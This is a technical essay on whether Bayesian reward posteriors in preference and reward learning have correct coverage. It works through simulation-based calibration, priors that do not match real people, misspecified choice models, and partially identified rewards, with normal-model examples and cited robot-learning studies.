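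Errors in a reward posterior's correlations can matter more than errors in single rewards. A robot choosing between two routes needs to know the difference between their total rewards, and pairwise comparisons give information only about differences. Checking coverage square by square, as in the gridworld test, doesn't show whether the posterior has the right correlations. An analyst should also rank the quantities that the system's decisions depend on.

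In principle, SBC can detect any error in a posterior. Modrák and colleagues prove that it can do so when the quantity tested is the ratio of the correct posterior density to the computed one. But an analyst who could calculate this ratio would already have the correct posterior and wouldn't need the test. In practice, they found that the likelihood is a good general substitute.

### Testing near the observed data

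Standard SBC averages over the whole prior, which may include many rewards that the data have already ruled out. As *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) points out, the test can therefore miss an error that affects only a small region, even if the real data point to that region. It can also flag an error in a region that no longer matters.

An alternative, posterior SBC, starts from the observed data. The program draws a truth from the posterior given those data, simulates new data from that truth, and computes a second posterior from the observed and new data together. It then ranks the truth among draws from the second posterior. The ranks should again be uniform, because the first posterior acts as the prior for the new data.

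Säilynoja and colleagues tested two mathematically equivalent ways of coding a model of 50 groups with five observations each. The sampler explores the two versions differently. Both passed standard SBC with 500 runs. In posterior SBC, one version failed on a data set in which the groups differed a lot and the observations within each group hardly varied, and the other failed on a data set with the opposite pattern. Neither version was reliable for all the data that the prior allowed, but standard SBC hid the failures by averaging over data sets drawn from the prior.

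They found the reverse with a model of hare and lynx populations, using pelt records from 1900 to 1920. Standard SBC indicated a problem, mainly because the prior allowed combinations of birth and death rates that produced unrealistic populations and made sampling difficult. Posterior SBC showed no problem near the real data. It was also faster, taking 2.5 hours for 500 runs, compared with 6.5 hours for 250 runs of the standard test.

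When a test draws truths from a posterior, each new analysis has to include the observed data behind that posterior. Otherwise even an exact posterior looks miscalibrated, as it did when Cai and colleagues drew truths this way but kept the original prior for each new analysis.

Suppose the observed reading in the normal example is 3. The simulated truths then have mean 1.5 and variance 1/2, but the original prior has mean 0. By Cai and colleagues' formula, the 90% intervals contain only 75% of the truths.

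Posterior SBC removes the mismatch. Write the truth as 1.5 + u, where u has variance 1/2, and the new reading as 1.5 + u + e, where e is noise with variance 1. The posterior given both readings has variance 1/3, and its mean is a third of their sum:

(3 + 1.5 + u + e) / 3 = 1.5 + (u + e)/3

The error, which is the truth minus the posterior mean, is (2u − e)/3. Its variance is (4 × 1/2 + 1)/9 = 1/3, which equals the posterior variance, so 90% of the 90% intervals contain the truth.

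Cai and colleagues had hoped to use truths drawn from the posterior to correct approximations in the region that matters. In the normal example, this correction would make an exact posterior worse, moving its mean from half of the reading to three quarters and shrinking its standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues expect the correction to work better for models that estimate the prior from many similar groups, because the groups' posterior draws together resemble draws from the prior.

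Posterior SBC uses real data, but it does not test the model against real people. The observed reading drops out of the error (2u − e)/3, whatever its value. A correct program would therefore pass even if a person's reading came from a process that the model gets completely wrong. The real data determine where the test checks for computational errors, but the truths and the new choices still come from the model.

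### Why a pass is no evidence about people

We can now state precisely what a pass shows. Let "fits" mean that the prior and the choice model describe real people well. By Bayes' rule, the odds on "fits" after a pass are

odds after = odds before × P(pass | fits) / P(pass | doesn't fit)

The two probabilities on the right are equal. The result of the test depends on the prior, the choice model, the software and the simulation's random numbers. None of these would change if real people were completely different, so the test would produce the same numbers. For a correct program and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, both probabilities are 95%. Their ratio is 1, so an analyst who gave the model a 30% chance of fitting people before the test should still give it 30% afterwards. The same holds for every version of SBC described above, including those that rank the likelihood.

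Researchers who develop these tests state the limitation clearly. Talts and colleagues write that the calibration they check is "limited exclusively to the computational aspect of our analysis". Modrák and colleagues say that SBC can't reveal a mismatch between the model and the process that generated real data. Hermans and colleagues assume that their simulators match reality and call any gap between the two "orthogonal to our work".

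Teams that test their software carefully may also choose their assumptions carefully, so learning that a team's software passed could slightly raise our confidence in its model of people. But this would be evidence about the team, and anyone who already knew how the team chose its assumptions would learn nothing more from the pass. The prior may also come from data on people, in which case the simulated rewards could resemble real ones. The evidence for that resemblance would be the data rather than the pass, because the program would pass just as easily with a made-up prior.

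Failing the test isn't evidence about people either, and a program that fails can have better population coverage than one that passes. Suppose a bug doubles the width of every interval in the normal example. The 80% intervals would contain 99% of prior-drawn truths, and the SBC histogram would have a clear hump. Now take the users from the first section, half with θ = 1 and half with θ = 2, whose readings are twice as noisy as the model assumes. The correct program's 80% intervals contain the truth for 51% of these users, while the faulty program's intervals contain it for 84%.

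Simulations can be more informative when the analyst deliberately mismatches the simulator and the model. Bajgar and colleagues did this for β. They used four values, ranging from nearly random experts to optimal ones, and trained QVIRL on every combination of true and assumed β. With few demonstrations, it predicted the experts' best actions most accurately when it assumed they were less rational than they were. Such experiments show how much a wrong β would matter, but because the experts are simulated, the results don't show which β real people have or whether people follow the Boltzmann rule at all.

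A defender of SBC can reply that no interval can be trusted unless the computation is correct. The program with the doubled intervals did well only by luck, so it isn't a counterexample. The bug widened the intervals by an amount unrelated to how noisy the users were, so nobody could have known in advance that the intervals would suit these users. With other users, they could have been far too wide or still too narrow.

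We can trust an interval only if we have reason to believe that the prior and the choice model describe people, and that the interval follows from them. SBC supports only the second premise, but evidence for the first isn't enough without it. SBC also makes later failures easier to diagnose. If a reward posterior has already passed SBC and then does badly in a test with human data, an analyst can concentrate on the prior and the choice model. Without that check, the fault could equally be in the software, as it was with AVRIL, and better assumptions about people wouldn't fix it.

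## How much coverage is lost when people's rewards do not follow the prior?

We can isolate the effect of the prior by keeping the choice model correct and changing only the distribution of true rewards. If real preferences vary three times as much as the prior assumes, a 90% interval based on one reading contains the true reward for only 54% of people. Observing more choices from each person restores the coverage, unless people care about something that the model leaves out.

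### Who the intervals miss

In the normal example, the prior for θ has mean 0 and variance 1, the reading is y = θ + e, and the 90% interval is y/2 ± 1.163. The interval contains θ when |θ − y/2| is below 1.163. Replacing y with θ + e and doubling both sides turns this into

|θ − e| < 2.326

For one person θ is fixed and only e varies, so

fixed-truth coverage = Φ(2.326 + θ) − Φ(θ − 2.326)

| True θ | Coverage of the 90% interval | Share of the prior at least this far from 0 |
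|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 100% |
| 1 | 91% | 32% |
| 2 | 63% | 5% |
| 3 | 25% | 0.3% |

Coverage averaged over the prior is still 90%, but it is lower for people with unusually strong preferences. When the interval misses someone at θ = 3, for example, it is almost always too low. *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* notes that such outliers are often the cases of most concern, like students who do badly on tests or counties with high home radon levels.

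An analyst could ignore the prior and report y ± 1.645, which has 90% coverage at every θ. That interval is 41% wider.

### Populations that differ from the prior

Now let the preferences of real people follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The difference θ − e then has variance 1 + s², which gives

population coverage = 2Φ(2.326 / √(1 + s²)) − 1

Coverage is 96% at s = 0.5, 90% at s = 1, 70% at s = 2 and 54% at s = 3. A prior centred in the wrong place can lower coverage by a similar amount. If people's preferences have the assumed spread but a mean of 2, coverage is 59%.

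Assuming too much variety in people's rewards is much safer than assuming too little. When the prior standard deviation is 3 and the true standard deviation of people's rewards is 1, coverage is 92%, and the interval is ± 1.56 instead of ± 1.16.

Coverage can also fall when the prior has the right mean and variance but real preferences aren't normally distributed. In the normal example, the worst possible population has about 80% of people at zero and the rest near 2.2 or −2.2, and coverage falls only to 89%. With weaker data, the coverage of a 95% interval can fall as low as 74%, according to *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*. The 74% arises when the data are almost uninformative, so that the interval is the middle 95% of the prior, from −1.96 to 1.96. If 26% of people are just outside those limits and everyone else is at zero, the population has the assumed variance of 1, but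 the interval misses the entire 26%.

### How more choices wash the prior out

With n independent readings from the same person, the posterior mean is the sum of the readings divided by n + 1, and the posterior variance is 1/(n + 1). The prior acts like one extra reading of zero. The error of the posterior mean is

(θ − sum of the n noise terms) / (n + 1)

Across the population, the top of this fraction has variance s² + n, so

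population coverage = 2Φ(1.645 × √((n + 1) / (n + s²))) − 1

| Readings per person | Coverage when s = 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 100 | 89% |

The prior pulls the estimate towards zero by θ/(n + 1), while the noise in the readings moves it by about √n/(n + 1), so the ratio of pull to noise is θ/√n. For someone at θ = 3, the pull is three times the noise after one reading but only 0.3 times after 100. The prior stops mattering once n is much larger than θ², so people with extreme preferences need the most readings.

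This recovery requires the choice model to be right, as it is here by construction, and the prior to allow for the truth. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) explains that when the model is right, the posterior concentrates on the true value as data accumulate, although a conflict between prior and data can still spoil the inference before that happens. If an analyst uses a uniform prior from −2 to 2, the intervals for someone at θ = 3 have 0% coverage however many readings come in, because the posterior gives no probability to values above 2.

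The readings must also come from the same person. If a thousand users give one reading each, each user's interval depends on the prior as much as if that user were the only one. Finally, the data must identify the quantity being estimated, because otherwise the prior still affects the estimate no matter how many readings there are.

Real choices also carry less information than the readings in this example. Suppose each choice is between a quiet street and a fast one that differ in value by θ, and β is 1. A choice with probability p then carries p(1 − p) times the Fisher information of a reading, or a quarter as much for someone who is indifferent. Someone with θ = 3 picks the quiet street 95% of the time, so each choice carries about 1/22 as much information as a reading, and it takes about 550 choices to match 25 readings. Better questions would help, such as asking how long a detour the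 person would accept to stay on quiet streets. But few users will answer hundreds of questions about one preference, so the prior often still matters.

### When the model leaves out something people care about

A reward model usually scores an option by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. If pedestrians care about shade and the model has no feature for it, their true reward lies outside the hypothesis space, the set of reward functions the model can represent. This is an extreme case of a wrong prior, because leaving shade out is equivalent to assigning zero probability to every nonzero weight on shade, and no amount of data can raise a probability of zero.

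Suppose quiet streets tend to have trees, so that a liking for shade adds 0.5 to every reading of the preference for quiet, giving y = θ + 0.5 + e. The values of θ still follow the prior exactly, but the model attributes the extra 0.5 to quiet, and its intervals narrow around the wrong value. Coverage of the 90% interval falls from 88% after one reading to 21% after 25 and below 0.1% after 100.

The mistake may do no harm while the quiet streets are also shady, because the model still predicts the right routes. It matters when the same pedestrian moves to a district where the quiet streets have no trees. A prior-drawn test would show 90% coverage in both cases, because none of its simulated pedestrians care about shade.

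### Detecting missing features in robot learning

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) looked for signs of this problem in people's behaviour. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, the robot infers β together with the feature weights instead of using a fixed β. If some set of weights explains a demonstration well, the posterior is higher for those weights with a high β. If none does, the person looks almost random under every hypothesis, and the posterior is higher at low values of β for all of them. This works only if the overall size of the weights is fixed, because doubling every weight and halving β leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

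In a test of the method, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the participants were told to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to the correct weights with a high β. When they were told to keep it away from their own bodies, which the model had no feature for, the posterior spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

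The method failed when the missing feature was correlated with a known one. When participants stood in a different place, with the arm's start and end points unchanged, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop mattered. This is the same mistake as concluding that someone who wants shade wants quiet. The error did not show up in β because the wrong explanation fitted well. β stayed low for other participants, whose paths did not avoid the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence, so varied demonstrations help.

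A low β can also be a false alarm. The robot's feature for closeness to the table rewarded immediately lowering the cup to table height, but most people lowered it gradually. Their demonstrations looked like poor attempts at a goal the robot did know about, and the robot needed all 12 together to identify the goal clearly.

In another study with 12 people, participants pushed the arm to correct its movements. The robot that estimated β learned fewer wrong lessons from corrections about features it didn't know, and did no worse on features it did know. Estimating β avoids harm but doesn't produce a correct interval. As Bobu and colleagues point out, when all the probability is on β = 0, the posterior over the weights equals the prior, so the intervals are only as good as the prior.

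Later work mostly deals with a related problem, in which the robot has the right feature but the person hasn't taught it well. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own β. If distance from the laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, the person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations, so it says which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more. In a study with 12 people, extra demonstrations improved the learned reward slightly, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the robot gave this explanation, and made it slightly worse when it didn't.

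*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, changes the prior. The new prior keeps what the demonstrations showed about well-taught features, is flat for poorly taught ones, and is concentrated near zero for features that a language model labels irrelevant. The robot then asks the person to compare pairs of movements. After five comparisons in simulation, the learned reward did 13% better on average than the one learned with the standard method. The new prior also helped in a study with 12 people, but in that study the researchers told the robot which features had been poorly taught.

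Flattening the prior where the evidence is poor is a sensible response to the losses calculated above. Concentrating it near zero is riskier, because if a user cares about a feature that the language model rated as irrelevant, the user's true weight lies far out in the tail of the prior. Both studies also start from a list of candidate features, so a feature missing from the list is never considered. And both measure how good the robot's chosen movements are, which is weak evidence about whether its intervals contain people's true weights.

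*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2026)* instead estimates how much information could be missing. It adds a hidden factor to each recorded sequence of actions to represent anything the person knew that the data omit. If a small factor is enough to make the actions look optimal, the inferred reward deserves more confidence. The factor's size is informative only if the analyst restricts how it can enter the reward.

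### Checking the prior against real choices

When the features are right but the weights may not follow the prior, statisticians can use a prior-data conflict check, which tests whether the observed data would be surprising if the prior were right. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking (2019)* describes it as a version of George Box's check that uses only the part of the data that affects the likelihood. In *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016) instead measure how far the data moved the posterior from the prior and compare this with the distance expected under the prior. In the normal example the two checks always agree, because the posterior moves further from the prior as y gets further from zero.

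Under the prior, the reading y has variance 2, so a check at the 5% level flags any reading beyond ± 2.77. Someone at θ = 3 is flagged 59% of the time. The other 41% of the time, noise brings their reading within the ordinary range and the check does not flag them. The 90% interval then always misses the truth, since it contains 3 only when the reading is above 3.67.

Pooling people works much better. If s = 3, readings have variance 10 instead of 2. A check on 20 people would detect that difference more than 99% of the time, and would detect the difference at s = 2 about 90% of the time.

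However, the readings could also have a variance of 10 when the prior is right, if preferences have variance 1 and noise has variance 9. The posterior mean should then be 0.1 times the reading, whereas it should be 0.9 times the reading if preferences have variance 9 and noise has variance 1. Several readings from each person would distinguish the two cases, because only the noise varies between one person's readings.

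### Priors fitted to earlier participants

An analyst can also estimate the prior from people who have already used the system, an approach called empirical Bayes. In the normal example, the analyst estimates the prior variance by subtracting the known noise variance of 1 from the variance of the earlier readings. With s = 3, the estimate is 10 − 1 = 9, and using it restores population coverage to 90%. Coverage for someone at θ = 3 rises from 25% to 90%.

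*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) used a fitted prior with real people. Participants searched a simulated town for gunmen and decided at each building whether to send in an armoured robot, which protected their health but took extra time. A recommender system inferred how much weight each person put on health. Its prior was uniform for one group of 24 and, for another group of 30, an "average" distribution obtained by running the inference on data from an earlier experiment.

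With the uniform prior, adapting the recommendations to each person's inferred weights raised average trust from 0.42 to 0.65 on a 0-to-1 scale. With the fitted prior, trust was about 0.72 whether or not the system adapted. Bhat and Shi take this as a sign that the fitted prior was already close to people's values. That is plausible, but they didn't measure coverage. A prior can be right about the average person and still be too narrow for the others. All 54 participants were students at one university, from the same population as the earlier data, and Bhat and Shi warn that a prior this accurate would be harder to get for a more diverse group.

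A simple way to fit the prior is to compute a posterior for each earlier participant and average them, but the result still partly reflects the starting prior. If the analyst in the normal example starts with variance 1 when the true variance is 9, the average of the posteriors has variance 3. Starting from a very wide prior, as Bhat and Shi did, tends to make the fitted prior too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow.

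Coverage can also drop because a small sample leads the analyst to underestimate the variance of preferences. Suppose the true variance is 1 and the analyst estimates it from 30 people with one reading each. About one time in twenty, the estimate will be 0.25 or lower, and at 0.25 coverage is 63%. *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* notes that many analyses ignore this uncertainty, although methods for widening the intervals to allow for it date from the 1980s.

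Other methods rely less on the shape of the fitted prior. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) does not assume that the prior is normal. But even a perfectly fitted prior guarantees coverage only on average across people. *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (Yu, 2016) constructs intervals that have the stated coverage for each group and uses data from the other groups only to make them shorter. On radon levels in 82 Minnesota counties, these intervals were narrower than the ordinary ones in 77. This guarantee holds only if the model of the noise within each group is correct, which for reward inference means that the choice model must be correct.

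None of these improvements would show up in a prior-drawn test, which takes its truths from whichever prior the analyst supplies. For people whose preferences have a standard deviation of 3, the three priors in the normal example compare as follows:

| Prior variance | Source | Prior-drawn test | Population coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assumed | 90% | 54% |
| 3 | Average of earlier posteriors | 90% | 82% |
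| 9 | Variance of earlier readings | 90% | 90% |

To compare the three, an analyst needs readings from people whose data played no part in fitting the prior.

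## Does more data help when the model of human choice is wrong?

More choices tend to narrow a reward posterior, but the narrower intervals are reliable only if the choice model is right and the choices can determine the quantity of interest. If the model represents a habit incorrectly, the intervals narrow around the wrong value and coverage falls towards zero. If it treats related answers as independent, coverage can stay at the wrong level however many answers are collected. If no choice can distinguish a value from a bias, the interval stops narrowing, and its position still depends on the prior however much data is added.

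### When the intervals do become reliable

In the last section's example, a prior three times too narrow gave 54% coverage after one reading and 89% after 100. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that coverage recovers with more data in a wide class of models.

Let θ₀ be the true value and θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the value that makes the observed data most probable. Let I be the Fisher information in one observation, which measures how sharply the data distinguish neighbouring values. With n observations and n large,

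posterior for θ ≈ N(θ̂, 1/(nI))

θ̂ over repeated data sets ≈ N(θ₀, 1/(nI))

The first line describes the analyst's uncertainty, and the second describes the estimate's actual error. Neither includes the prior. Because the two variances are equal, the interval θ̂ ± 1.645/√(nI) contains 90% of the posterior probability and also contains θ₀ in 90% of data sets.

For example, suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two options that differ by one unit of a good, and the good's weight and β are both 1. They take the better option 73% of the time, so I is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. The 90% interval is about ±0.37 after 100 choices and ±0.12 after 1,000, and its coverage is close to 90% in both cases.

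Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, and Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, set out the conditions. For independent observations, they amount to the following:

- The data come from the model, for some true value θ₀.
- Different values of θ predict different data.
- The number of parameters is fixed, and the predicted probabilities change smoothly as the parameters change.
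- θ₀ is not at the edge of the permitted range.
- The prior density is continuous and positive around θ₀.

The condition on the prior is mild, since almost any prior that allows for the truth satisfies it. The condition about edges can matter for reward models whose weights cannot be negative. If a user's true weight on a feature is zero, a central 90% interval never contains it, because 5% of the posterior lies between zero and the interval's lower end.

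Having many parameters can also cause trouble. Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises theorem with infinite-dimensional parameters*, showed that the theorem fails even for very simple models with infinitely many parameters, where coverage depends on fine details of the prior. Freedman warned that large finite models behave similarly, because the data outweigh the prior only when the sample is large relative to the number of parameters. A reward function with a separate number for every square of a big map may have more parameters than there are observed choices. Statisticians have since found partial remedies, such as the credible sets in *Nonparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems in Gaussian white noise* (2012), which have exact coverage in the limit for one infinite-dimensional model.

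An analyst can deal with edges and parameter counts by designing the model carefully. The first two conditions in the list are harder to meet, because they depend on how people choose.

### Intervals around the wrong value

Suppose a walking app is designed to learn how much weight a user gives to fitness compared with a pleasant view. The app uses the view as the reference feature, with its weight set to 1, and has already learned from choices between views that β is 1. Without such a reference, the app couldn't distinguish a low weight on fitness from careless choosing.

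The user's true weight on fitness is also 1, but because the benefits arrive months later, the user gives them a weight of only 0.7 when choosing a route. The model doesn't account for this discounting.

The app offers pairs of routes that differ only by one unit of fitness. The user picks the healthier route 67% of the time, where someone who counted fitness in full would pick it 73% of the time. The model can explain 67% only by a weight of 0.7. With a flat prior and the normal approximation, the results are:

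| Choices | Typical 90% interval | Coverage of the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 ± 0.35 | 59% |
| 400 | 0.7 ± 0.17 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 ± 0.11 | 0.2% |

The interval is centred 0.3 too low on average. After 100 choices the posterior standard deviation is 0.21, so the bias is 1.4 standard deviations and the interval is still wide enough to contain the true value more often than not. After 1,000 choices the standard deviation is 0.067, so the same bias is 4.5 standard deviations and the narrower interval contains the true value less often.

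To see why the posterior settles on 0.7, we need a measure of how badly a model predicts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a model distribution P_θ from the true distribution P₀ is

KL(P₀ ‖ P_θ) = Σ_x P₀(x) log[P₀(x) / P_θ(x)]

where x runs over the possible observations. It is the average log ratio of the true probability of an observation to the probability under the model. It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The pseudo-true value, θ\*, is the value of θ that makes the divergence as small as possible.

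The posterior concentrates on θ\* because Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods, so small differences in log-likelihood add up. In the app example, the divergence is zero at a weight of 0.7 and 0.0096 at a weight of 1, which is a tiny difference for a single choice. But if the user takes the healthier route in exactly 67% of cases, the likelihood of 0.7 is 2.6 times that of 1 after 100 choices, 47 times after 400 and about 15,000 times after 1,000.

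A divergence of zero means the model predicts these choices perfectly, so comparing its predictions with the user's actual choices wouldn't expose the error. A prior-drawn test would miss it too, and would give about 90% at every sample size.

Hoff and Wakefield (2012), in *Bayesian sandwich posteriors for pseudo-true parameters*, point out that in many problems the pseudo-true value matches the population quantity the analyst wants, so a wrong model can still give the right answer. If the app only needs to predict which route the user will take, 0.7 is the right number. But if it recommends routes, it will prefer 0.8 units of view to one unit of fitness, although this user values the unit of fitness more. Bochkina notes that statisticians usually assume the pseudo-true value is the one they are interested in, but that assumption needs to be justified for a reward posterior.

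The pseudo-true value can also depend on which questions the analyst asks. Suppose a different user counts fitness in full but picks at random one time in five. Comparisons between options that differ by one unit of fitness lead the model to a weight of 0.78, while a difference of three units leads it to 0.61. An analyst who saw both results would know that something was wrong with the choice model. For the user who discounts fitness, both sets of questions lead to 0.7, so comparing the results would not reveal the error.

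A smaller bias takes more choices to lower coverage noticeably. Coverage drops to 74% when the bias equals the posterior standard deviation, which happens after about 50 choices if the user counts fitness at 0.7 and after about 5,600 if the user counts it at 0.97. A roughly correct choice model may therefore be good enough for one person who answers a few dozen questions. Pooling answers from thousands of people to estimate an average weight is riskier, because if they all discount fitness slightly, the pooled interval can be narrow enough to exclude the true average.

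### Intervals of the wrong width

An interval can also have the right centre and the wrong width. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem for wrong models. As data accumulate, the posterior again approaches a normal distribution, with

posterior covariance ≈ V⁻¹ / n

Here V is the second derivative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence at θ\*, or a matrix of second derivatives if there are several parameters. It measures how quickly the model's predictions get worse as θ moves away from θ\*. But over repeated data sets, the estimate θ̂ varies around θ\* with

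actual covariance ≈ V⁻¹ D V⁻¹ / n

where D is the covariance, under the real process, of the score, which is the derivative of one observation's log-likelihood at θ\*. Statisticians call V⁻¹DV⁻¹ the sandwich covariance, because D sits between two copies of V⁻¹. If the model is correct, D equals V and the two formulas agree. Otherwise the posterior can be too narrow or too wide, because it gets its width from V alone.

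Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a model that assumes readings have variance 1 when their real variance is σ². The posterior's 90% interval is θ̂ ± 1.645/√n, but it should be σ times as wide. Its coverage is

2Φ(1.645/σ) − 1

Coverage is 59% if σ is 2 and 99.9% if σ is 0.5. It doesn't depend on the sample size, because the interval's width and the estimate's typical error both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. More data make the estimate more accurate, but an overconfident interval stays just as overconfident.

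A model of a series of yes-or-no choices can't go wrong in quite this way. If a user takes the healthier route 67% of the time, the variance of a single choice has to be 0.67 × 0.33. So if the model gets the percentage right, it also gets the variance right for independent answers to the same question.

But real answers may not be independent. Suppose the app asks its questions in sessions of 31, and the user's mood pushes the whole session one way, so any two answers in the same session have a correlation of 0.1. We can apply the theorem by treating each session as one observation. The variance of a session's total is then 1 + 30 × 0.1 = 4 times the variance under the model. The real sampling error is therefore twice what the posterior implies, so the interval's coverage is 59% even if its centre is right.

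Adding sessions doesn't improve coverage, and lengthening them reduces it. With 100 questions per session and the same correlation, the variance is 10.9 times what the model predicts, and coverage drops to 38%. The analyst would do better to spread the questions over more days.

Correlation can also make the intervals too wide. A user who likes variety might take the quiet street today because they took the fast one yesterday, so the overall percentage varies less than it would if the choices were independent. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) finds that credible sets can also be overconfident or conservative in models that link many people through a shared distribution.

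The sandwich covariance would correct the interval's width but wouldn't move its centre. In the fitness example, the answers are independent and the model fits them perfectly, so D equals V. The correction therefore leaves the interval unchanged, and coverage after 1,000 choices would still be 0.2%. When Kleijn and van der Vaart describe these credible sets as "correctly centered", they mean centred on the pseudo-true value, which may be far from what the person values.

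### A value and a bias that always appear together

In the fitness example, the analyst didn't know about the user's habit. But even an analyst who knows about a bias may not be able to tell from the choices how large it is.

Suppose a route planner always lists the quiet street first, and people lean towards whatever comes first. Let v be the value a user attaches to the quiet street over the fast one, and let b be the pull of the first position. The user takes the quiet street with probability

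1 / (1 + exp(−(v + b)))

The analyst includes both terms in the model, with priors v ~ N(0, 1) and b ~ N(0, 0.2²). The choices depend only on the sum, s = v + b, so with unlimited data the analyst learns s exactly and nothing more. The posterior for v is then normal with

mean = s / (1 + 0.04) = 0.96s

variance = 0.04 / (1 + 0.04) = 0.038

This variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.20. For a user who is close to indifferent, the posterior narrows as follows:

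| Choices | Standard deviation of v, bias uncertain | Standard deviation of v, bias known to be zero |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0 |

Unlimited choices from this list are about as informative as 100 choices without the bias. The remaining uncertainty comes entirely from the priors, which determine how s is divided between value and bias.

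A test on prior-drawn truths would show 90% coverage. But suppose the real bias is 0.6, three times the standard deviation the analyst assumed. For an indifferent user (v = 0), s is 0.6 and the 90% interval for v runs from 0.25 to 0.90. The interval misses the true value for every v below 6.6, which is more than six prior standard deviations above zero. If real biases vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.6, the interval contains the true v for 42% of people.

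With unlimited data, chance no longer affects the interval, so for a given user it either always contains the truth or never does. Fixed-truth coverage is therefore either 100% or 0%, and the 90% in the prior-drawn test is the share of simulated users whose intervals contain the truth.

Data from other users don't solve the problem. If everyone has a bias of 0.6 and values average zero, s will average 0.6 across users. But that average could mean either that people like quiet streets or that they like whatever the planner lists first.

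Economists call a quantity partially identified when even unlimited data would only narrow it down to a set of values, the identified set. If the analyst assumes only that the bias is between −0.6 and 0.6, the identified set for v is s ± 0.6, and the credible interval above is about half as wide. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes a general result that Moon and Schorfheide proved in 2012: under partial identification, Bayesian credible sets end up inside the identified set and are too narrow to have their stated coverage for every value in it.

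One response is to report the identified set itself. Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, put the prior on the choice probabilities, which data can determine, and then find the parameter values compatible with each draw from the posterior. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the resulting posterior concentrates on the true identified set. They also show that the posterior probability of an empty set can reveal a wrong model. In the street example the set is never empty, because any percentage of choices fits some combination of v and b, so no pattern of choices from this list could show that the assumed limits on the bias were too tight.

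A different kind of data would help. If the planner listed the quiet street second half the time, those choices would give v − b, and averaging the two results would give v. This works because moving the street in the list doesn't change its value. The same method wouldn't work for exercise, because nobody can make its benefits arrive immediately.

### Reward functions that produce the same behaviour

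Identification can fail even if people have no biases. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sorts reward functions into equivalence classes. Functions in the same class would produce exactly the same data, so data of that kind can never separate them. If someone follows the Boltzmann rule, their reward can change in two ways without changing their behaviour.

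The first is potential shaping. Give every place s a number Φ(s), and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. For example, let Φ be 10 in a park and 0 everywhere else, and suppose that later rewards count in full. Entering the park now earns 10 extra points and leaving it costs 10. Every route that starts and ends outside the park has the same total as before, so a walker would choose exactly as before. Demonstrations therefore can't tell us whether the walker gets those 10 points on entering, although they can tell us how much better one whole route is than another.

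The other way is to move reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a minibus drops its passengers at the park or the market with equal probability. A ride worth 2 if it ends at the park and 0 if it ends at the market has the same average value as one worth 0 at the park and 2 at the market, so people would board equally often in both cases. If roadworks then send 90% of the buses to the park, the ride is worth 1.8 under the first reward function and 0.2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if enough actions have different effects in the new environment, the learned reward may provide almost no information about them. The problem disappears if the reward depends only on the place and the action, not on where the action leads.

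Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measure how much demonstrations leave open. They study a close relative of the Boltzmann rule, in which the person also anticipates the randomness of their own later choices. Given the observed probabilities π(a | s) of each action, one can pick any function v(s) and find a reward that fits perfectly:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

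Here v(s) is the total future value of being at s, T gives the probability of each next place, and λ corresponds to 1/β. On a map with 64 squares and four moves from each, the reward function has 256 numbers. The four move probabilities in each square must add up to one, so even perfect knowledge of the behaviour gives only 192 independent values. This leaves 64 numbers in the reward function undetermined, one for each square. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for continuous spaces.

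Cao and colleagues also show that we can recover a person's reward up to a constant if we observe them with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. Researchers could watch the same pedestrian in several districts, but they can't easily change how much that person cares about the future.

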